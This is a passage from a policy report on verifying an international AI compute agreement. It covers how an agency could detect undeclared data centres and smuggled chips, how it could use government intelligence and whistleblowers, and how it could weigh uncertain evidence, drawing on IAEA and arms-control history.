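However, the map benefits from openness that an agency could not count on. Companies announce their data centres, newspapers report on them, and American local governments publish many of the permits. Coverage of China is much thinner. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's data is opaque.

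Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for the largest operating sites in November 2026:

| Data centre | Power for computing hardware |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts |

The owner of a data centre too large to hide could still leave many of its chips out of a declaration without contradicting the satellite evidence. About one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, and even smaller errors matter at the largest sites. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, uses more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. If its true power capacity were 1.4 times the estimate, the site would have another 378 megawatts, enough for about 250,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each.

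Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 would then need about 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, mainly because its chips are more efficient. Analysts who know a site's power but not its chips could easily be wrong about its capacity by a factor of two.

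### Why small sites are hard to see

The earlier examples assumed 1 kilowatt per chip, but 1.5 is more realistic. An H100 uses up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI usually adds 74% for the rest of the computing equipment and then another 20% to 40% for cooling and other losses, for a total of 1.5 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip.

At 1.5 kilowatts per reference chip, sites of different sizes could do the following:

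| Power of the site | Chips | Compute in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 670 | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 months |
| 5 megawatts | 3,300 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 87 days |
| 10 megawatts | 6,700 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 43 days |
| 100 megawatts | 67,000 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 days |
| 1,000 megawatts | 670,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 10 hours |

The 3,200 chips needed to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days draw about 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at 10 megawatts, and Epoch AI says it can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts.

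Giant sites need new land, new power lines and years of construction, and there are few enough to examine individually. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts just over 350 campuses above 100 megawatts publicly announced since early 2021. A 5-megawatt cluster could fit inside an existing building, and many factories and ordinary data centres use as much electricity.

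Screening so many ordinary buildings also produces false leads. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that use about 5 megawatts, and ten of them contain hidden clusters. A screening method that catches 90% of the clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce nine real leads and about 100 false ones. Inspectors could visit all of these buildings, but most of the owners would have done nothing wrong, and governments might lose patience. If the method wrongly flagged 10%, there would be about 1,000 false leads.

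### Electricity records and building permits

Electricity records could help because a grid operator knows its large customers even when their buildings look ordinary. An agreement could require countries to give the agency a list of every customer that draws more than, say, 1 megawatt, and the agency would compare the list with the register of data centres. Inspectors could then ask about large users with no obvious reason to need so much power.

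Utilities already reveal useful details about data centres. The power company in Memphis published an annotated satellite image of Colossus showing that a planned substation would supply 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists infers that a third substation could supply about as much because it is similar in size. The power company also announced that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts and that a substation was under construction to provide it.

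National totals for electricity use would be far less useful than customer records. In a country with average demand of 30,000 megawatts, an error of 0.1% in the total is 30 megawatts, enough to power 20,000 chips. Grid records also miss sites that generate their own electricity. According to Uptime Institute, the largest proposed AI campuses would do this, although their power plants would be easy to see from above.

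Building permits can reveal a data centre before it opens. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the owner, the address and blueprints. Epoch AI uses generator capacity to help estimate the whole site's power, but some large data centres have far too little backup to run at full power. Plans also change, and many local governments do not publish permits. The agency could ask countries for unpublished permits, but a government hiding its own data centre could choose not to issue any.

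### Following the chips and the money

Every undeclared data centre needs chips, and most countries have to import them. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so the agency could compare their records. Epoch AI did this for Malaysia and China and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

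The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 100,000 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16. Epoch AI calls the gap "consistent with" smuggling, but it does not prove smuggling, because customs records do not show how many of the servers contained restricted chips, and countries can legitimately differ over how they value goods or where a shipment came from.

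A sudden increase in trade is even more ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia might have been building data centres, or traders might have been sending the chips on to China. Inspectors could tell which by checking whether the chips had arrived at declared sites.

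Individual shipment records provide more specific leads but reveal only a small share of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which would buy around 430 chips at the price above. C4ADS also found government procurement records showing that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips. It counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the total.

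Suppliers' accounts are better for estimating totals. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing, which rose from $11.3 billion in the 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion in 2025. Analysts use Nvidia's comments to investors to split this revenue among types of chip, then divide each amount by the price of that type. The result is an estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold, but it does not show where they are now. Even a careful count can contain large mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction in April 2026 of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, because analysts had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which is close to that of the reference chip.

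Suppliers could also collect more information about buyers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips and "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Shell companies could evade both the customer checks and the banks' flags unless someone investigated who owned them.

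Comparing a company's chip purchases with its stock can expose a gap even when the company's ownership is unclear. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The gap of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI allows that none of the chips may have gone to China. An agency with inspection rights could ask for the serial numbers of the chips that are unaccounted for.

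### How many chips have been smuggled

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then provides evidence of how many chips can move without appearing in official records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

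Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, analysts added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. They then raised it to 530,000 by assuming that public cases cover about a quarter of all diverted chips, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

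The second estimate covers sales inside China. Analysts multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, from about 200 to 12,000 a year. After adding chips that buyers imported without a dealer, they arrived at 700,000 chips.

These inputs are weak. Two cases make up about 90% of the 282,000: Megaspeed, and an indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that only $510 million worth reached China. The assumed detection rate of 25% is partly borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so the agreement between them is less reassuring than it looks.

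Other estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It based this partly on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

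China could truthfully declare chips that were smuggled to it in breach of American law, and selling them is legal within China. But it might leave them out to protect its suppliers. An amnesty for chips acquired before the agreement would remove that reason for omitting them, although the United States might dislike rewarding smugglers.

For the agency's ledger, the width of the range matters more than the central estimate. The range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 400 times the 3,200 chips the agency would want to detect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. If China declared 2.5 million on the same basis, outsiders could not tell whether it had omitted 300,000, but they would have good reason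 to doubt a declaration of 1 million.

Outside estimates can therefore expose an enormous omission in a country's opening stock but cannot show that the stock is complete.

### Training across several sites

A developer can split a training run across several sites. Each site can train its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites can regularly exchange their changes to the weights. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres. Those were large sites with fast private connections, so this does not show that training would work as well across many small sites.

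If developers could split a large training run across many small sites, satellites and other methods that look for individual sites would become much less useful. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips and 48 megawatts, which is well above the limit of reliable satellite detection. If ten sites shared the work, each would need less than 5 megawatts, and the run could be as hard to see as the 10^25 FLOP example. Wasil and colleagues listed computing spread over smaller sites as an important limitation in 2024.

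Even if analysts found one of the sites, they might not recognise it as part of a larger group. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch often cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it they use.

Splitting a run between sites still leaves evidence. The developer has to obtain 32,000 chips, so customs data, sales records and serial numbers remain as useful as before. The run uses at least as much electricity in total, although it appears on ten ordinary bills instead of one large one. The sites also need to send each other changes to the model. For the earlier model with 400 billion parameters, one full set of changes takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per change. If network companies had to share their records with the agency, repeated transfers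 of that size between unrelated businesses would be a reason to ask questions.

The agency should therefore put more effort into tracking chips as multi-site training improves. It should also add up the chips that one owner or customer controls across all sites, because a rule that applied to each site separately would encourage them to split their chips among more sites.

### Collecting public information

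Someone would have to bring all these leads together. The IAEA's database of public information, the Open Source Information System, does this for nuclear safeguards. It can collect text, photos, videos and audio. Krawec explains that software tags each item by publisher and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and predicts its relevance so that analysts can start with the most promising items. Each analyst is responsible for particular countries and corrects wrong tags.

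An AI version could tag items by company, model and type of hardware. It could also replace the tag for the stage of the fuel cycle with one for the stage of the chip supply chain, from factory to data centre. To find undeclared data centres, it would need building permits, electricity connections, procurement notices and satellite images, as well as the company and shipping information that Krawec suggests.

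Suppose the system collected three items about the same industrial estate within six months: a permit for 12 diesel generators, a request for a 20-megawatt grid connection, and a notice that a contractor had won an order for cooling equipment. If the register listed no data centre there, an analyst could order a detailed satellite image for a few hundred dollars and ask the country what the building was for, since a cold-storage warehouse might also explain all three.

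Using several kinds of evidence also makes a site harder to hide. If images, electricity records and trade data each had an independent 50% chance of revealing it, at least one would do so 87.5% of the time. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a government that hid a site from one source would probably try to hide it from the others.

Most entries in the collection would concern countries with a free press and public permits, so analysts would have to avoid treating a long file as a sign of guilt or a short one as a sign of compliance. In countries that publish little, the agency would depend more on insiders and on intelligence from other governments.

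## Intelligence from governments and insiders

Governments may learn of a secret project in another country through spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and the people who work on the project know about it first-hand. The agency could use information from both without spying itself, but it would have to test each claim and protect its source.

### Why the agency would not have its own spies

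The IAEA relies on intelligence from governments. Baker describes how national intelligence agencies voluntarily tip it off about suspect sites, which it then investigates. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, a book about confidential information in international bodies, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson explain why governments seldom let such a body collect its own intelligence. Governments would give up an advantage they consider vital to their security, have to pay for the new service, and risk being spied on by it. Baker and colleagues add that countries already live with spying by other governments, whereas an agency with spies would be a new risk.

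Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look. If the United States accused China of hiding a data centre, many governments would wait for a neutral inspector to confirm it. Acton notes that arms control agreements generally allow governments to share intelligence with inspectors, but that doing so is controversial and risky for both sides.

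### Following one tip

Suppose a government tells the agency that a neighbouring country has installed 6,700 reference chips, which need about 10 megawatts, in a former printing works. As evidence, the government offers a recording of a phone call about cooling equipment and a spy's copy of a delivery list with 40 serial numbers.

A few named staff at the agency would first agree with the government providing the intelligence on who may see each item and whether inspectors may mention it to the accused country. They would store the material separately from the agency's ordinary files. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that the organisation had built a separate, secure computer system for sensitive technical details.

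Analysts would then look for signs of forgery. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes. One letter was signed with the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. To check the delivery list, analysts could ask the manufacturer whether it had made chips with those serial numbers and shipped them by the date on the list. The recording would be harder to authenticate, because software can now imitate voices.

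Genuine material may still be of little use. Foreign Policy (2012) argued that a leaked Iranian page of calculations about a nuclear weapon's yield could not support claims of weapons work, because outsiders knew too little about the page.

Analysts should also consider why a government is sharing a tip. It might want to embarrass a rival, get inspectors into a competitor's data centre, or send them to the wrong place. The tip may still be true, since rivals have the strongest reasons to watch each other, but analysts should look for confirmation from another source.

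The confirmation has to be independent. Suppose analysts give the tip a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4), then learn that the printing works draws 10 megawatts. If they would find this 80% of the time when a tip is true and 10% when it is false, the odds rise eightfold to 2 to 1, or 67%. Next, a second government reports the same site. If that would happen 60% of the time with a real cluster and 10% without one, the odds rise sixfold to 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the second government merely heard the story from the first, its report adds nothing and the chance stays at 67%. Analysts would therefore need to know where each government got its information, which governments may refuse to tell them.

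The agency could use the serial numbers to test the tip without exposing the spy. If the register places the 40 chips at a declared data centre, inspectors could include them in a routine sample of 300 and ask to see all 300. The operator would have no reason to suspect a leak. If the register lists the chips as destroyed, the agency could recheck the certificates.

When questioning the accused country, the agency would rely on evidence it could have found by itself, such as an electricity record or a commercial satellite image. It could ask about every building in the region that uses more than 5 megawatts for no obvious reason, so that the printing works would be one of eight buildings on its list. The country might have a good explanation, which inspectors could check.

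If the explanation was unconvincing, the agency would request access, citing the electricity record and the image. It would show the accused country the secret material only if the government that supplied it agreed. Sometimes asking any question would reveal the source, for example if only three people knew about a hidden room. The agency might have to wait for other evidence while the chips kept running.

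### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors unusually broad powers. The IAEA then discovered an advanced secret nuclear programme that its routine inspections had missed, as the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) recounts. On 28 June 1991, inspectors acting on American intelligence found a convoy of lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment near Fallujah. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors took photographs, and Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

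The discovery made intelligence a normal part of the IAEA's work. A former inspector recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, that the IAEA first gained access to satellite images and environmental sampling because of Iraq. Intelligence services still controlled the images. But Iraq is a poor guide to how much access an AI agency would get, because Iraq had just lost a war and had little choice about admitting inspectors.

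### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea was the first big test of the new methods. In its first declaration, in May 1992, it reported a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, described what followed in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from its production. The two did not match, which implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had produced the plutonium in several operations instead of one, but it could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The former inspector in PNNL's interviews says that North Korea allowed the sampling because it did not know how much the samples could reveal.

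A tip then suggested where the missing waste might be. In September 1992, two IAEA officials visited a building near the plutonium plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw only military equipment inside. Satellite images taken during construction later showed them a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. The officials also visited another suspected site and ruled it out as unrelated to nuclear work. More images from that autumn showed a probable waste store being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Its layout resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the IAEA already knew about.

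| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November–1 December 1992 | Blix asks for an informal visit to two sites, with samples |
| 9 February 1993 | The IAEA formally requests a special inspection |
| 22–25 February | The Board sees the satellite images in a closed session and backs the request |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council |

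The case established that the IAEA could act on intelligence about an undeclared site and show that intelligence to the Board. The images were persuasive partly because the IAEA's own samples were already inconsistent with the declaration. Blix also insisted that a country could not block an inspection simply by calling a site military.

But inspectors never got into the two sites. In May 1994, North Korea hastily unloaded its reactor in a way that stopped inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. In its later account of the case, the IAEA concludes that it was never able to verify the first declaration.

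An AI agency would need to act faster than this. The Board took 51 days after the formal request to find non-compliance, and in that time the 6,700 chips in the example could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A country could also remove the chips by lorry, leaving only cables, cooling equipment and electricity bills as evidence. Separating a kilogram of plutonium, by contrast, leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, according to Blix.

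### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows the risk of inspectors getting too close to intelligence services. The Security Council created it in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts and supplied it with intelligence. In the mid-1990s its inspectors began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraq for its own purposes.

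The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. Espionage was only part of the reason, as Iraq had also obstructed the inspectors for years. But Iraq had long accused them of spying, and now other governments had reason to believe the accusation. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

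An AI agency would be an even more attractive cover for spies, because its inspectors would bring antennas and network taps into the data centres of the world's leading AI companies. It should employ its own staff, let the inspected country examine the inspectors' equipment, and accept intelligence from governments without giving any back. Some information would always get back, because a government that sends a tip learns something when inspectors visit the site, and more when the agency publishes its findings. The agency could at least give every member the findings at the same time.

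### Why governments withhold what they know

Even a government that wants to expose a violation may keep quiet. Carnegie and Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma". Revealing intelligence can help punish a violator, but it can also show the violator, and everyone else, how the government obtained it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders then knew which graves outsiders had found, and were able to destroy them and scatter the evidence.

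Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why publishing the government's conclusions without the sensitive details rarely works. Investigators need the details to follow up the claim, and other countries have little reason to believe an interested party's accusation without proof. Sharing the details only with close allies is not enough either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but it would also need the votes of countries such as Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

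Governments can share intelligence without making it public if an international body can keep the details secret, check them with its own experts and publish only its conclusions. After the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential information, the United States gave it intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the argument on nuclear weapons. They collected data on intelligence that governments had given the IAEA and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

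The increase in sharing fits the theory well, but better secrecy may not be the only cause. Around the same time, the Cold War ended, the discoveries in Iraq alarmed governments, and the IAEA was acquiring better technology. The fall in suspected facilities is even harder to interpret, because countries may have given up secret projects or become better at hiding them.

An AI agency would also find it harder to keep intelligence secret. One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation's members expected a few countries known for hacking to get into some of its systems. He still considered the protection useful because it kept out everyone else. Such intrusions would be a more serious problem for an AI agency, because the countries with the best hackers include the United States and China, whose compliance matters most. The agency might have to keep the most sensitive tips on paper,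 or ask intelligence officers to show them in person and take them away.

### Selective sharing and the right to reply

An agency that depended on governments for intelligence would tend to investigate those governments' enemies, because governments decide which secrets to share. The United States found clear signs in 1978 that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but did not make them public. Carnegie and Carson suggest in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that governments may hide violations of an agreement to protect it, because publicity makes cheating look common and makes other countries feel threatened.

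Governments also choose when to share intelligence. Israel bombed a secret reactor in Syria in September 2007, but the United States did not brief the IAEA about it until April 2008, which gave Syria seven months to clear the site. Schulte, then the American ambassador to the IAEA, notes that senior officials gave much of the same information in a background briefing on 24 April.

Countries with weak intelligence services would depend on those with strong ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each would want to catch the other. This should work reasonably well for those two, but would be less reliable for a close ally of either or for a violation that both preferred to ignore. The agency should therefore conduct some random inspections, so that a country with no powerful enemies would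 still face checks.

The accused country also needs a chance to defend itself, which is difficult if it cannot see the evidence. The agency could give it a summary that leaves out the source, but a vague accusation is hard to answer. British courts sometimes use "special advocates", lawyers with security clearance who examine secret evidence for someone not allowed to see it. The agency could appoint similar experts to challenge each tip. A tip could justify a question or a visit, but the agency should not find a violation without evidence that the country can examine and dispute.

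### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

People inside a secret programme may know more than any foreign intelligence service. In August 1995, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Soon afterwards, Iraq gave UN inspectors a huge collection of documents. An AI agency could make it easier for less senior people to come forward without leaving their country.

Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes as one of the few methods that countries could introduce without new technology. People who might notice a violation include researchers, managers, electricians, security guards, chip suppliers and accountants. Tampering with a chip's security features would also require rare skills. One academic estimated that the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so the agency could offer many of them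 a private way to report.

A hostile government may try to stop people from reporting. Encrypted messaging offers little protection if a camera records the employee's screen or someone has tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues propose that countries send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the agency has secured. Every visit would last the same time, so that a long conversation would not reveal a whistleblower. The agency could not meet everyone, because the chipmaker TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees, but it could concentrate on those most likely to know something.

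The country might send impostors or leave people off the list if it does not want inspectors to talk to them. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media, and ask the people who are sent questions that someone in their job should be able to answer. Each impostor would also be one more person who could report the deception.

Some employees will have seen evidence of a violation without realising it. An engineer who spent March training a large model would not know that the company had reported the chips as idle. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. Employees would read them on a computer that holds the company's files, while representatives of the company and the agency supervise from where they cannot see the screen. The agency could hash the files to check that the employee had read the same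 declaration it received.

Rewards could persuade more people to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank paid $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

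Member countries would have to pay into a fund for whistleblower rewards, because an AI violation might produce no fine to share. Large rewards could attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when other evidence confirms the report. They also mention asylum, which may matter more than money to someone whose government considers the report treason.

Companies would accept these meetings only if employees could not use them to give away trade secrets. The agency and the country could agree in advance on what inspectors may ask and what employees may disclose. An engineer could say that an undeclared training run took place, when, and on which cluster, but could not hand over the model, its data or its code. Employees could tell their company if inspectors pressed them for more.

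### Interviews

Inspectors could also interview staff who do not intend to report anything. If a company claimed that 20,000 chips had been idle for a month, inspectors could separately ask a technician about repairs, a manager about staff shifts and an engineer about waiting times for chips. Each could lie, but their answers would have to be consistent with one another and with the site's records. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well established, but they do not know how well interviews would work against people who had rehearsed. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

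A contradiction between two interviews would be little more than a lead, since honest people also forget dates. Inspectors could use it to choose which records to examine or which work to re-run in the trusted cluster.

### How many people would know

Both methods work best when a violation needs many people. Baker and colleagues estimated how many people work on a large model by counting the contributors named in the 2024 versions of three developers' papers. The last column below adds an illustration that applies the sampling formula for missing chips to people, assuming that everyone named knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it.

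| Model | Core contributors | All named contributors | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 94% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 99.5% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | Over 99.9% |

The counts are only a rough guide. Each developer defined "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's figures exclude staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. The lists probably also omit many people who build and maintain data centres.

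The percentages are optimistic, because a government planning a violation would choose loyal people and tell each as little as possible. If only 20 people understood what they were working on, the chance of a report would fall to 18%. If all 287 contributors to GPT-4 knew but each had only a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of a report would be 25%. Fear would also affect everyone at once, so each person's chance of reporting would not really be independent of the others'.

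Automation could shrink the group further. The papers date from 2024, and developers have since handed much more of their programming to AI. In the illustration, if 30 people could do the work of 287, the chance of a report would fall from 94% to 26%. Even if AI could do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain, including the organisation's leaders, the staff who oversee the AI systems and the workers who build and repair data centres.

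One proposal is to require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A country could remove this training or never carry it out, but someone would have to make that decision, and that person could become a whistleblower. The agency would still be relying on far fewer people than before. As research teams shrink, it should spend more time with electricians, chip suppliers and maintenance crews, who may not know what a model is for but would know that a building full of chips exists.

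## From evidence to a finding of compliance or violation

Chip counts, meter readings, satellite images and insiders' reports would give the agency many clues, but few could prove a violation alone. The agency would have to combine them into a judgement, decide how sure it needed to be, and know what to do while the answer was unclear.

### The weakest check sets the limit

Suppose three of the agency's four checks would each catch a serious violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 40%. A country that wanted to cheat would choose a violation that only the fourth check could catch, so the agency's chance of catching it would be about 40%, well below the four checks' average of 77.5%. Baker and colleagues call the least reliable check the "weak link" of a verification system.

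Raising one of the strong checks from 90% to 99% would leave the overall chance at 40%. Adding a second method to the weak check, with an independent 40% chance of success, would raise the overall chance to 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The weak check might well now be the search for undeclared data centres, because a cluster that could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days can be too small for satellites to find reliably.

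The argument assumes that a cheating government knows which check is weakest and can afford to exploit it. Building a secret data centre costs far more than misusing an existing one, so a government might choose misuse to save money, even at a higher risk of detection.

Small violations are another exception, because a country could split one large violation between two checks. The weakest check would catch the whole violation 40% of the time. Splitting it would raise the chance of being caught to 51% if each half had an independent 30% chance of detection, but lower it to 19% if each half had only a 10% chance. The safety margin described earlier is a defence against such splitting.

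### Combining clues

Analysts could combine clues the same way they weighed the tip about the printing works. Suppose they start with a 5% chance that a warehouse hides an undeclared cluster (odds of 1 to 19). They then learn that the warehouse uses far more electricity than its declared business needs. If 60% of warehouses with hidden clusters and 10% of ordinary warehouses would show this excess, it is six times as likely when there is a hidden cluster. The odds therefore rise to 6 to 19, a 24% chance.

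Next, an employee reports seeing racks of AI chips inside. If such a report is four times as likely when the cluster exists as when it doesn't, the odds that it exists rise to 24 to 19, a probability of about 56%. But if the employee had only heard about the electricity use and guessed the rest, the report would repeat the first clue and the probability would stay at 24%. Analysts who missed the connection would wrongly raise their estimate to 56%.

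The result also depends on where the analysts start:

| Chance before any clue | After the power anomaly | After an independent insider report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 5% | 24% | 56% |
| 20% | 60% | 86% |

Rival governments would probably start from different estimates. For a warehouse in China, the United States might start with a 20% probability of a violation, and China with 1%. The agency could avoid some of this argument by publishing how strongly each clue indicates a violation and letting governments apply that to their own starting estimates. It could test the strength of some clues by measuring how often they appear at known clusters and at ordinary buildings.

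A visit that finds nothing is also evidence. If inspectors would find a real cluster 80% of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds that one exists to a fifth of what they were, which lowers the probability from 56% to 20%. That is still four times the original 5%, so the agency might want a second visit before closing the case.

### False alarms

Suppose the agency monitors 200 declared sites, and each has a 2% chance per year of triggering a false alarm, perhaps because a meter fails. The agency would get four false alarms a year on average. If real violations happened once every ten years and the monitors caught 90% of them, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

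The agency could wait until two independent monitors raised alarms at the same site in the same year. False alarms would then drop to 200 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.08 a year, or one every 12 or 13 years. The agency would catch fewer violations (81% instead of 90%, if each monitor catches 90%), but about half of the double alarms would be real. The two monitors would need to have as little in common as possible, since a fault in a shared power supply, for example, could set off both.

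An agency that treated every alarm as an accusation would soon lose its members' support, but one that had found innocent explanations for 40 alarms in ten years might dismiss the 41st too easily. Baker and colleagues see one benefit in the cost of investigations, because it gives operators a reason to keep their equipment and records in order.

### How much doubt to accept

Governments have to decide for themselves whether 56% is enough to act on, even with better statistics. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Their seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors.

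Under President Eisenhower, American negotiators had insisted that the number of inspections follow from scientific facts about detection. The two sides then bargained over the number. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) recalls that the United States had asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year before reducing its request to between eight and ten. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. He replied that inspections were generally unnecessary and that he had offered them only to reach an agreement.

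The United States soon reduced its request to seven inspections. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963) reported that the US government worried about hidden underground tests below five kilotons, although progress in seismology had weakened the case for inspections. Soviet objections were not mainly about seismology either. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the American ambassador in Moscow wrote in July 1962 that Khrushchev feared inspectors would locate his missiles and, probably more importantly, wanted to hide how weak he was.

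The two sides stayed at seven and three inspections, and they also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed later in 1963 left underground tests legal, and the National Security Archive notes that such tests then became routine. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than a technical expert's figure. He expects the same problem in agreements on AI.

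For an AI example, suppose the agency has a list of 20 suspicious buildings, one of which hides a cluster. Three random visits a year have a 15% chance of including that building, and seven have a 35% chance. If the cluster stays where it is and inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chances over four years are 48% and 82%. Seven visits clearly give more assurance, but this calculation can't determine whether that is worth four more opportunities for spying each year.

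Governments could make the judgement explicit by comparing the harm from two kinds of mistake. It makes sense to act when the chance of a violation is higher than:

harm from acting wrongly ÷ (harm from acting wrongly + harm from failing to act)

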